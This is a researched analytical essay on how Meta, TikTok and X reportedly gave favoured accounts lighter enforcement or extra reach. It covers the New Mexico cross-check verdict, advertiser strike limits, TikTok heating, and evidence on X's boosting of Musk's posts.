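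Meta's main defence on this part of the case was that cross-check changes only how Meta applies its rules, not the rules themselves. Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem* reports that Zuckerberg "strenuously disputed" that the list undercut the promise of removal without exception. If a senator's post comes down after five days of review, Meta has literally kept that promise, but most people who hear it will assume that the senator's post comes down about as fast as their own. Some flagged posts from cross-checked accounts were never reviewed and stayed up, so for those posts Meta did not keep the promise even literally.

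Law360's *Meta's Slow Content Reviews Not Biggest Concern, Jury Told* reports that Meta's longtime head of content policy testified that leaving some violating posts up for days during extra review was "less of a concern" than wrongly removing an acceptable post by a high-profile account. That view is defensible, but at the lowest overturn rate Meta gave the Oversight Board, the wait was justified only if a wrongful removal was more than twice as bad as leaving a violating post up. The testimony is also hard to reconcile with a promise of removal without exception, since it describes a deliberate decision to temporarily tolerate some violations by prominent people.

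Meta's lawyer Dane Butswinkas told jurors in his closing argument that Facebook protects users from 99% of the content that violates its standards (Schuettler, 2026, *Facebook accused of deceiving users in New Mexico*). Even if this is right, it doesn't answer a claim about unequal enforcement, because the overall rate can be high while most of the violating content that Facebook misses comes from a small group of widely followed accounts.

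### How many accounts were on the list

The deposition made two new figures public. According to Rijo, cross-check covered 13,500 American accounts in November 2020 and more than 799,000 American individuals, entities, groups and pages on 29 August 2025. These figures are hard to reconcile with those already public.

| Date | Count | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | At least 5.8 million | Users in the program | *Wall Street Journal*, from internal documents |
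| November 2020 | 13,500 | Accounts in the United States | Rijo, from the deposition |
| 16 October 2021 | About 660,000 | Users and other entities | Meta's public description of cross-check |
| 29 August 2025 | More than 799,000 | Individuals, entities, groups and pages in the United States | Rijo, from the deposition |

The two figures for 2020 could describe the same list at the same time only if Americans made up about one in 430 of the people on it, which is very unlikely. By the Oversight Board's count, the United States and Canada together had 20% of the listed accounts. If that share had applied in 2020, the *Journal*'s total would imply more than a million accounts in the two countries.

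The 13,500 figure may count something narrower, such as one tier of the program or one type of account, while the *Journal* counted everyone with any kind of cross-check status. Facebook may instead have drastically cut the list before November 2020, perhaps when it restricted who could add accounts, but this is less likely. Meta's October 2021 total implies about 132,000 accounts at 20%, so even allowing for Canada's share, the American part would have had to grow several times over in the 11 months after the cut. Settling this would require knowing which tags and types of account each figure includes.

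The claim of 59-fold growth, which comes from dividing 799,000 by 13,500, is therefore weak. The evidence for growth since 2021 is stronger. The American list alone was longer in August 2025 than Meta's figure for the whole program in October 2021, and about six times the 132,000 accounts estimated above for the United States and Canada. Some of the increase could come from counting groups and pages differently. But real growth would be consistent with Meta's request for the Oversight Board's advice on extending the program that March.

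A longer list may mean that Meta now protects many more journalists and small organisations from mistaken removals, so it isn't necessarily less fair. But if Meta did not hire enough reviewers to match, everyone on the list could wait longer for review, and violating posts would stay up longer.

The 2025 count also had limited value as proof of deception, because the statements at issue date from 2010 to 2021 and the state needed to show what Facebook was doing in those years. The count is more relevant to whether the court should order Meta to change its practices now.

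### What the jury and the judge found

On 25 September, after two weeks of evidence, the jury found that 26 of the 29 statements were misleading. The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) reports totals of 43,899,720 wilful violations for unfair or deceptive practices and five for unconscionable practices. Mathew issued his judgment on 21 October.

The Dispute Index, which worked from the judgment, lists equal enforcement among the subjects of the 26 statements the jury found misleading, along with data practices, misinformation and hate speech. Rijo adds that the longest passage in the judgment is about cross-check. The issue therefore seems to have mattered more to the outcome than it would appear from the headlines.

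However, the jury rejected one of the state's claims about how Facebook took down harmful posts, according to Valdes-Rodriguez (2026) in *Meet the New Mexico Judge Who Just Ordered META to Pay*. Her newsletter celebrates the ruling and is openly hostile to Meta, so she had little reason to invent a setback for the state. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* lists the subjects as data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and Facebook's investigation of outside app developers. It doesn't list equal enforcement, perhaps because Law360 counted those statements under hate speech or misinformation.

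The best-known findings concern privacy. MPR News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) quotes Mathew as saying that Facebook had promised users control of their data and that "This was false." After Cambridge Analytica, Facebook promised to tell people when apps misused their data, but according to Hendricks' account of the order, the company notified users about only two apps out of thousands. Apps tied to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. The order quotes a private email in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it."

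None of this is evidence about cross-check, since a company could mislead people about apps and still enforce its content rules evenly, or the reverse. The $25 billion penalty covers all 26 statements together, so it would be wrong to cite it as the penalty for cross-check. The verdict also did not make cross-check illegal. The jury decided that Meta had misled people, and the company can still give listed accounts extra review.

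### How $5,000 became $25 billion

The jury counted 43,899,720 violations by multiplying each misleading statement by its potential audience in New Mexico. At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would be $219,498,600,000. Mathew held that the law would justify this sum but reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. He added 15% annual interest until Meta pays, or roughly $10.3 million a day.

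The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on the method of counting violations. The jury's total implies an average audience of about 1.69 million people per statement. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, report that New Mexico had 2.1 million residents and 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020. The average audience is therefore larger than the number of Facebook users in the state that year. The total also counts the same person up to 26 times, once for each statement. If a court counted each statement once, regardless of audience size, the maximum penalty would be 26 times $5,000, or $130,000, a negligible amount for Meta.

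Before the ruling, the state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion. MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company warned that the penalty the state wanted would make legitimate businesses "flee New Mexico in droves". Meta's stronger objections are legal ones, that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed, and that a penalty in the billions violates the constitutional guarantee of due process and the ban on excessive fines.

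Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Knauth and Novak Jones that the judgment's most vulnerable point was that it counted violations without proof that a particular person saw a statement. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University also saw "a lot of duplicative counting". Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law thought size alone would not invalidate the penalty, because the statute allows a sum for every wilful violation.

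Meta has said it expects to win on appeal, and it may challenge both the verdict and the penalty. Torrez expects the process to take three or four years. If a higher court rejects only the counting method, the finding that Meta misled people would stand, but the penalty would be much smaller. Other companies would then know that they could lose such a case and pay little.

### What compulsion added, and how long it took

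The Oversight Board depended on Meta's cooperation, whereas New Mexico could demand documents through the court and question witnesses under oath. The state obtained a count of the American list that was almost four years more recent than the total on Meta's public page. It could also make the chief executive answer questions about his own promises, and present internal emails and employee warnings to show what the company knew at the time.

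The Board, though, had already obtained details of how cross-check works that a count can't provide, such as how long violating posts stayed up. A subpoena can force a company to hand over records it has, but it is of little use for something the company never measured, and Meta may never have measured the penalties for listed users.

The state's approach was also much slower. The Board delivered its opinion a little over a year after Facebook asked for it. New Mexico took about five years to go from its complaint to Zuckerberg's deposition and the trial, and an appeal could delay the final outcome until 2030. Facebook's lawyers argued at trial that many of the details were out of date. The delay is a serious weakness for an outsider who wants to know whether a platform applies its rules uniformly today, because the system may have changed several times before a court rules on it.

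### Deception law as a remedy

A big advantage of deception law is that states can use it without a new rule about algorithms or equal treatment. A state only has to prove that the company's statements were misleading. It does not have to show that every listed user got an unfair benefit, or settle whether extra review for a war reporter is justified.

The same feature limits what the law can achieve, because a company can comply by changing its words without changing its practice. It could disclose the exception, which would at least let people argue about it. Or it could replace its clear promises with vague language about "appropriate" enforcement, which would leave the public worse informed and with no false statement to sue over.

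Vagueness can hurt a company's business, however. *Meta Fined $25B Over Privacy, Content Moderation* (MediaPost, 2026) quotes Mathew as writing that Facebook's wrongdoing relates to how it "induces people onto the platform and ultimately keeps them there." If promises of privacy and fair treatment bring in users, a company that withdraws those promises could lose some. How many is uncertain, since few people read a platform's rules before they join and many have no good alternative.

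An injunction could address the practice itself. New Mexico wants the court to appoint an independent monitor, and Mathew has postponed that decision until both sides file further arguments. A monitor with access to the lists and decision logs could check how Meta treats comparable posts from listed and unlisted accounts, a check that neither the verdict nor the penalty requires.

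## Lighter penalties for large advertisers and popular creators

A monitor who compares only how a platform treats individual posts could miss a privilege in how it penalises accounts. County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) quotes Meta's promise, in its published rules, to act against accounts that "egregiously or persistently violate our policies". The phrase does not specify how many violations count as persistent. If Meta allows one advertiser eight violations and another 500, it can remove the same ads from both and still let the second break the rules for far longer.

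### Meta's strike limits

According to a 2024 internal Meta document that Reuters described in November 2025, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. According to other internal documents in the same article, some bigger spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. The article is the first of several that The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints.

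Both figures are minimums, and it isn't clear that high-value accounts had any upper limit. The limit for other advertisers also varied. The Santa Clara complaint cites a *Wall Street Journal* report on a 2024 document that gave a range of eight to 32 automated strikes, or four to 16 if Meta employees escalated the problem.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. In the replies included in the article, he does not dispute the strike figures, and total reports could fall even if Meta were lenient towards its biggest spenders.

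Suppose two advertisers each run 100 ads a day, ten of which are scams, and Meta catches a quarter of the scams and records a strike for each. Each advertiser then collects 2.5 strikes a day. An advertiser with a limit of eight strikes would last about three days and run 32 scam ads, while one with a limit of 500 would last 200 days and run 2,000.

An advertiser with a limit of *T* strikes runs about *T*/*d* violating ads before Meta bans it, where *d* is the share of violating ads that Meta catches.

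| Share of violating ads caught | Limit of 8 | Limit of 32 | Limit of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 32 | 500 |
| One in four | 32 | 128 | 2,000 |
| One in twenty | 160 | 640 | 10,000 |

The advertiser with the limit of 500 always runs 62.5 times as many violating ads as the one with the limit of eight. If strikes against advertisers expire after a year, as strikes against users do, the higher limit could amount to immunity. An advertiser that collected one strike a day would lose its account on the eighth day under the lower limit but would never reach 500.

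The lower limit is also less strict than it looks, because a banned fraudster could sign up again under another name. A criminal gang would need 63 accounts with a limit of eight to get as many strikes as one account with a limit of 500, which would be inconvenient but possible.

There is a reasonable case for giving large advertisers a higher limit. If Meta's software wrongly flags one ad in a thousand, a retailer that runs 10,000 legitimate ads will collect about ten strikes, and a limit of eight would ban it even though it broke no rules. But at that error rate, a retailer would have to run 500,000 legitimate ads to collect 500 strikes. Meta could also allow for volume by publishing a limit on the share of an advertiser's ads that break the rules. That limit would apply equally to everyone, so it would not be an exception. The name "High Value Accounts" suggests that Meta looked at revenue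 instead. Meta could surely afford to have a specialist investigate accounts that bring in so much money after their eighth strike.

Outsiders can sometimes count an advertiser's removed ads, although they can't see its strikes. According to the Santa Clara complaint, the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 63 scam advertisers that Meta had authorised to run political ads. Thirty of them kept advertising after Meta had removed some of their ads, and six of those accounts paid Meta over $1 million each before it disabled them. One advertiser ran 59 identical copies of a scam ad. Meta removed more than three quarters of them, at least 45, but let the advertiser upload the ad again. If each removal counted as a strike, this account had passed even the limit of 32. But Meta may count identical ads that it removes together as one violation.

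### Charging suspected fraudsters more

According to the documents, Meta also required its software to be at least 95% certain that advertisers were committing fraud before banning them. It is unclear how this test worked alongside the strike limits. At 95% certainty, the chance of a mistake is 5%, so by the inequality used earlier for cross-check, such a cautious threshold makes sense only if a wrongful ban is about 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster carry on.

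Meta charged likely scammers who fell below the threshold more to win an ad auction, and called this surcharge a "penalty bid". Stone said it was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in testing, scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly. This may well be better than doing nothing when Meta is unsure about an advertiser.

A lighter penalty is much harder to defend when Meta has already found the violations. In 2024, Meta determined that more than half the ads run by Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its top 200 advertisers worldwide, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the company more. It told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company but did not say when.

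According to a February document, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If it did operate as a limit, banning one very large advertiser would have used up far more of the allowance than banning hundreds of small ones. Staff would then have had a reason to treat big spenders more leniently even without a separate rule for them.

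### Partner protections in China

China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can advertise on them to people abroad. Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the agencies' ads had a protection known inside Meta as "whitelisting" or "mistake prevention". When Meta's software flagged one of these ads, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it. That review could take days or never happen. Cross-check delays enforcement in the same way, but here Meta also earned money from the ad during the delay. Meta acknowledged in an internal document that the delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives by gaining massive impressions".

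This protection was easy to pass on, unlike a politician's cross-check status. The 11 agencies shared their accounts with smaller agencies, which rented them to advertisers that Meta knew little about. Yinolink, an official Meta partner, promised customers an "80% lower chance of suspension than other regular agents". Another partner, Digital Pyramid, offered "Whitelisted ad accounts" in Meta's directory, according to the Santa Clara complaint. Resellers have a reason to exaggerate, so these offers are better evidence that a market existed than that the protection worked as well as they claimed.

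Horwitz told three resellers that he intended to break Meta's advertising rules, and showed them ads that promised a return of 10% a week. Each set up an account for him for $30 or less plus a commission. At least two of the accounts came from Meta's leading Chinese partners. His ads ran for a week that November and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

Horwitz also wrote that Meta often shut down flagged ads immediately if the advertiser did not use such an agency, and that he had confirmed this in an early test. The contrast suggests that his rented accounts gave him an advantage. But Meta's software may never have flagged the later ads, in which case the protection played no part, and only Meta's records could settle the question.

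In May 2025, Meta's staff found 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million worth of rule-breaking ads in the previous month. More than 75% of the spending came from accounts with partner protections. The protected agencies sold most of Meta's Chinese advertising anyway, so Meta's response is stronger evidence of favouritism than that share. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague answered that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of the ads, and wanted to check first that the staff responsible for ad growth did not object.

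Stone said that these figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts. He said that over 18 months Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads submitted through Chinese partners, usually before users saw them. He also said that Meta cut the commissions of partners that ran too many violating ads. Shortly before the article appeared, Meta deleted its partner directory and said it was reviewing the program.

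### Lawsuits and a European investigation

Several governments and a consumer group have since taken action against Meta over scam ads, but no court has yet ruled on the strike limits. The Virgin Islands Department of Licensing and Consumer Affairs' *Complaint* (2025) came first, in December 2025. The Consumer Federation of America filed a class action in Washington, and PPC Land reports that its complaint repeats the strike limits of eight and 500. Santa Clara County sued in May 2026. Rhode Island sued on 22 October and was the first American state to do so, according to its attorney general's office (*Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*).

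Santa Clara, like New Mexico, compares Meta's practice with its promises. Meta tells the public that its Community Standards "apply to everyone" and that it removes violating content "as soon as we become aware of it". The second promise is hard to reconcile with leaving flagged agency ads up for days, although Meta could reply that it isn't aware of a violation until a person has confirmed the flag. The strike limits are harder to challenge. The county can argue that rules which apply to everyone should carry the same penalties for everyone, but Meta can answer that it never promised a particular limit.

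The lawsuits have not made the figures more certain. Santa Clara based its allegations on its lawyers' investigation and on public documents, and it repeatedly cites the Reuters articles. Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that Rhode Island's complaint cites them too. If the cases go ahead, the plaintiffs may be able to obtain the full documents, including any that explain why high-value accounts had a different limit. Meta called the Rhode Island suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year. According to Quartz (2026), it also intends to contest the consumer federation's claims, which it says misrepresent its work.

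On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor done enough to reduce it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue.

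The Commission did not accuse Meta of treating large advertisers more leniently, and Meta could satisfy the Commission's main suggestions while keeping unequal strike limits. One suggestion, verifying who is behind each ad, would make it harder for banned advertisers to return under new names. On its own, this would widen the gap between large and small advertisers, because small fraudsters could no longer start over with no strikes so easily, while high-value accounts would keep their 500-strike limit.

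### TikTok's creator labels

At TikTok, the reported leniency came earlier, when moderators decided whether a video broke the rules. *Forbes* obtained a recording of a September 2021 meeting about "creator labels", which TikTok reserved for accounts with more than five million followers. Videos from these accounts went through a separate moderation queue, according to Engadget's *TikTok reportedly gives 'a bit more leniency' to popular accounts*. Washington Examiner's *TikTok gives preferential treatment to celebrities, employees claim* identifies the meeting as one of TikTok's Trust and Safety team, which handles moderation. A speaker said the company did not want to treat these users "like any other accounts".

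The *Guardian* separately saw internal messages about tags such as "top creator". The Line of Best Fit's *TikTok reportedly gives special status to certain accounts* reports that an adviser told a group of more than 70 moderators to be "more lenient" towards top creators in "edge cases". An anonymous employee took this to mean that moderators should not apply the policies to a top creator's video they considered an edge case. The tagged accounts included those of the British television presenter Michael Barrymore and the YouTuber Ethan Payne, though it wasn't clear whether either man knew.

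TikTok denied the *Forbes* account. Its spokeswoman, Jamie Favazza, said that the company "is not more lenient" towards accounts above the five-million mark, according to Basic Thinking. She used the present tense, and the meeting took place in 2021, so her statement could be true if TikTok had since changed its practice. If she meant that the practice had never existed, her statement would be hard to reconcile with the recording.

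Leniency in edge cases can make a considerable difference to people whose videos regularly come close to breaking the rules, although it seems minor compared with 492 extra strikes and would not protect a celebrity who posted something plainly forbidden. If moderators resolve every doubt in a top creator's favour, that creator collects fewer strikes than someone who posts the same material, and so takes longer to reach the same strike limit. This leniency is also very hard to prove from a single video, because either decision on a true edge case is defensible.

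If a platform labeled every account above a fixed follower count, such as five million, researchers could compare accounts just above and below it. Accounts with 4.9 million and 5.1 million followers should be much alike in other respects, so if removals dropped sharply just above five million, the label would be the likely cause. Researchers couldn't make this comparison if the platform chose the accounts by hand.

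### Heating

TikTok also favoured some videos that had broken no rule. In January 2023, Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* reported that staff could push chosen videos into the For You feed, the recommendations that TikTok's algorithm selects for each user. Staff called this "heating". They entered the number of views they wanted a video to get, and the system delivered them, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. *Forbes* based its report on internal documents and six current and former employees of TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance.

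Search Engine Land reports that an internal document, the "MINT Heating Playbook", put heated videos at around 1–2% of total daily views. TikTok confirmed that some American employees could boost videos, but gave a much smaller number. In Techyes' *Tiktok heating view boosts creators businesses*, Favazza says that only 0.002% of the videos in For You feeds are heated. Both figures can be right, because one is a share of views and the other is a share of videos. If they describe the same period, the average heated video got between 500 and 1,000 times as many views as the average video in the feed.

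TikTok said it used heating to diversify what people saw and to introduce them to celebrities and emerging creators. Heating could help a talented newcomer whom the algorithm had overlooked. But TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* reports that, according to *Forbes*' sources, staff also used it to attract influencers and brands. A business deciding whether to work with TikTok might then judge how well its videos would do there from a high view count that staff had chosen.

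Other creators lost out too, because a heated video took a place in the feed that the algorithm would otherwise have given to someone else's. They were unlikely to notice, since a video's view count doesn't show whether employees boosted it. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told *Forbes* that disclosing where and how TikTok used heating "would be a first step". Google and Facebook had already disclosed similar practices, according to TheWrap, which suggests that disclosure was practical for TikTok too.

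## Extra reach for chosen accounts on X

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X the following year. Engineers there reportedly built a boost for his account alone, whereas TikTok's staff boosted many creators. X has since published much of its ranking code, so outsiders have been able to look for favouritism there as well as in view counts.

### The Super Bowl boost

On 12 February 2023, Musk and President Joe Biden both tweeted their support for the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million impressions, while Musk's got about 9.1 million before he deleted it. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which draws on interviews and internal documents, Musk flew back to the Bay Area that night to demand answers. About 80 people worked on the problem, and his deputies told the engineers they would lose their jobs if they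 did not fix it.

By Monday afternoon, Twitter had deployed code that let Musk's tweets bypass the filters that choose posts for the feed and the rules that stop one account from flooding it. The code also multiplied the ranking score of his tweets by 1,000. Staff called this a "power user multiplier", although Platformer was told that it applied only to Musk. By one internal estimate, more than 90% of his followers then saw his tweets. After users complained, the company lowered the multiplier but continued to boost his tweets.

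The engineers had some reason to investigate, because some internal estimates suggested that Musk's tweets appeared only about half as often as they should have. Many people had blocked or muted him, which would reduce his reach even without a fault in the system. If a fault was suppressing popular accounts, fixing it for all of them would have been ordinary maintenance, but a multiplier for one account is an exception.

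Musk denied the story on 17 February. Mollman (2023) reports in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* that Musk called the article "bogus", blamed a departing employee and said that Twitter would take legal action. He also said that six months of likes and views showed that nobody had boosted his tweets "above normal levels", and that a bug had briefly made replies as prominent as ordinary tweets. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, who wrote the article, stood by their reporting. Twitter did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

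The bug could explain part of what users saw, since many of the posts crowding their feeds were Musk's replies. But a bug in the treatment of replies should have filled feeds with other people's replies too. The six-month review is weak evidence, because a boost lasting a few days would barely change a six-month average. "Normal levels" is also ambiguous. If engineers believed the system had been showing his tweets half as often as it should, they would have seen a multiplier that made up the difference as a return to normal.

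View counts can't settle the dispute either, because they vary so much that a high count for any single tweet proves very little. One of Musk's tweets that week got a reported 118.4 million impressions and the next got 49.9 million, while some from earlier in the month had fewer than 8 million.

### The "author_is_elon" label

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published part of the code behind its recommendations. Readers quickly found that it labelled some tweets by author, with labels including "author_is_democrat", "author_is_republican", "author_is_power_user" and "author_is_elon". Musk said the last one surprised him, according to Fortune (2023).

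Twitter soon removed the labels from the public code, in a change whose note described them as "stats collection code measuring how often Tweets from specific user groups are served". On this account, the labels counted Musk's appearances in the feed but did not increase them. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing (2023) found support for this because the code sent the counts to the platform Twitter used for experiments. He also pointed out that engineers who had shipped a special boost for Musk would want exactly these counts to see how it was working. The labels are therefore compatible with Platformer's report but don't confirm it.

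Measuring an account's reach can also lead to favouritism if a company uses the results to decide which changes to keep. Suppose engineers test 20 changes to the feed, and by chance ten of them raise Musk's reach by 5% and ten lower it by 5%. If the company adopts all 20, his reach hardly moves. If it drops the ten that lower his reach, the other ten compound to raise it by 63%, even though nothing in the final ranking code refers to him. Messing raised a similar concern about the party labels, since testing whether each change affected Democrats and Republicans equally could block safety features that affected one side more.

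After Twitter removed the labels from its public code, outsiders could no longer tell whether the company was still counting Musk's appearances. The old labels remained visible because GitHub, the site where Twitter published the code, keeps earlier versions.

### What published code can establish

Published code, if authentic, is good evidence of a preference that appears in it, and Messing saw no sign that Twitter's code was inauthentic. The code released in 2023 multiplied the scores of Twitter Blue subscribers' tweets by four for their followers and by two for other users. Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the study of mobile carriers, noted in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the subscription's web page advertised priority for replies but did not mention this boost for ordinary tweets.

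Finding no preference in published code is much weaker evidence, because the preference may be somewhere else. Suppose the code multiplies each post's score by a number from a table that the company keeps separately. The table could contain 1 for every account except one, and anyone reading the code would see a uniform rule. Settings that engineers can switch on for chosen users, and lists of accounts that bypass a filter, could hide a preference in the same way.

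The code Twitter released in 2023 did not include the weights in its ranking formula. Narayanan explained that Twitter stored them separately because it adjusted them often, so it had to publish them in another file. Messing found that the release lacked trained models, many of the models' inputs and much of the code for enforcing Twitter's rules. A product manager quoted by Fortune said a former engineer had estimated that the release contained around a fifth of the algorithm.

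Favouritism is also harder to detect when a trained model learns from past behaviour which posts people are likely to engage with. If a company boosts an account with a multiplier for several months, more people see and like its posts, and those likes enter the training data. The model may then keep favouring the account after engineers remove the multiplier. An auditor would find no rule that favours the account, only a prediction that people will like its posts.

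Readers of the code also cannot tell how much reach an advantage produces. Narayanan warned that doubling a subscriber's score does not necessarily double their audience. A small increase can lift a post above many others with similar scores, while a much larger one adds nothing if the post was already at the top. Likewise, the factor of 1,000 in Platformer's report does not necessarily mean 1,000 times the audience.

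### Code releases in 2025 and 2026

Musk had promised to update the 2023 code regularly. A commenter in mxstbr's Hacker News discussion, *Source code for the X recommendation algorithm*, noted that the repository then went more than two years without an update, until a new version appeared in September 2025. During that time, nobody could have used it to check how the feed currently worked.

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised that within seven days he would release all of X's code for recommending posts and ads, and that he would repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). X published a new system ten days later. It ranks posts with a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots. The transformer is adapted from Grok-1, an early model from Musk's company xAI.

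Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, argued in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the new version of the algorithm was less transparent than it looked, because a bias could now be in the trained model instead of in readable code. The 2023 code showed that Twitter was measuring Musk's posts but contained no multiplier for them, so Wiedemann overstated the case when he added that earlier versions had directly revealed a preference for those posts.

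In May, X added a small trained model that outsiders could run. X (2026) wrote in the release description that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. That leaves some heuristics, which are rules added by hand, and an exception for one account would be such a rule. Running the small model also couldn't show what the full model had learned about a particular account.

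X's release of 13 August 2026 went much further. It made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian article, reports that it included the working weights. For each post, the model estimates the probability *P* that a given viewer will take each of various actions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

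score = *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + …

A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. Blocking the author has a weight of −31.2, and reporting the post −234. The negative weights are large because those actions are rare.

Suppose a viewer has a 4% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of reposting it, a 0.5% chance of replying and a 0.02% chance of blocking its author. The post scores about 0.049, or 49 with a multiplier of 1,000. Without the multiplier, a post would score 43 even if the viewer were certain to take all 11 positive actions whose weights Antipov lists. The 2023 system used a different formula, but the example shows why a factor of this size would put almost any post at the top.

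The August code also contains a boost for new authors, which lifts some recent posts with few views from accounts with up to 1,000 followers. This favours some users over others, but X has published the criteria and anyone who meets them can benefit. Some of the settings depend on experimental groups, so a reader of the code can't be sure which values apply to a particular user.

X launched a tool called "Under the Hood" at the same time. It lets some users download statistics on the labels that may have limited the visibility of their posts. This could help someone who suspects that X is hiding their posts. But users can't look up anyone else's account, and the tool doesn't cover boosts. Outsiders could find a privileged account only if they had that account's file and the file recorded the privilege.

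Keith Coleman, X's head of product, said the company published the code so that people could audit and criticise it, according to Pensler in *Auf GitHub*. Unnamed researchers saw it before the release. But publishing the code doesn't prove that X runs the same code, with the same settings, on its servers. Musk had seemed to accept this in July, when he promised to open the entire codebase "with no exceptions" and to let outside reviewers confirm that the app used it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, was sceptical because of the earlier broken promises. The August release covered only the feed. Cryptographic methods could in principle prove that what X runs matches what it published.

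### The jump in July 2024

Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) looked for signs that X had increased Musk's reach. They compared the views, retweets and likes on his posts from 1 January to 25 October with those of other prominent political accounts, including Donald Trump Jr., Tucker Carlson, Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris.

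To find when Musk's numbers changed, the researchers first used a method called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which Iyer (2024) describes in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*. In a simple version, an analyst takes the number of views for each post, subtracts the average for the whole period and keeps a running total. Suppose six posts get 4, 4, 4, 10, 10 and 10 million views. The average is 7, so the running total goes −3, −6, −9, −6, −3, 0. It is lowest after the third post, just before views jump. Musk's numbers changed at about the time of the endorsement.

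They then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares one group's change with another's over the same period. The growth in other political accounts' views in July indicates roughly how much Musk's views would have grown without special treatment. The last column below divides his growth by theirs. For views, this is 2.38 ÷ 1.57, which means he got 52% more views than if his had grown at the same rate as theirs.

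| Measure | Musk | Comparison accounts | Musk's growth beyond theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 24% |

In raw numbers, Musk's posts gained about 6.4 million views each. This figure overstates the effect because, before July, his posts already averaged 4.43 million more views than the other accounts' posts. If the 6.4 million is a 138% increase, he started from about 4.6 million, and growth of 57% alone would have added 2.6 million. That leaves about 3.8 million to be explained by something specific to Musk.

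Audience growth is the least convincing of the innocent explanations. Musk's following grew from about 129 million in February 2023 to more than 200 million by July 2024, but such growth is usually gradual. If his views had risen steadily from January to October and he had posted at an even rate, the CUSUM method would have put the change near the middle of the period, at the end of May. A sudden jump in followers in July could still have contributed.

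A change affecting many accounts explains some of the jump. The comparison accounts also grew considerably. The second part of the study covered 56,184 posts by five popular accounts from each party, and engagement with those posts shifted on 14 July. The abstract quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* attributes this shift to possible "platform-level changes". But a platform-wide change needn't help everyone equally. If X had started showing people more political posts from accounts they didn't follow, the biggest and most provocative accounts might have gained the most.

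News is the hardest explanation to rule out. The other political accounts help control for general interest in the election and the shooting, but none of their owners was, like Musk, a billionaire who had just endorsed a candidate and was about to spend more than $100 million on the campaign. Musk had become a news story himself, so attention to him would have jumped on the same date even if X had not changed its code. The timing therefore supports news coverage and a code change about equally.

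The figures do contain one hint that X promoted Musk's posts. His views outpaced the comparison accounts' by more than his likes or retweets did, and likes per view rose by about 20% for him and about 46% for the others. Pushing his posts to people with little interest in them would produce this pattern, but publicity could too, by attracting curious readers who don't press "like".

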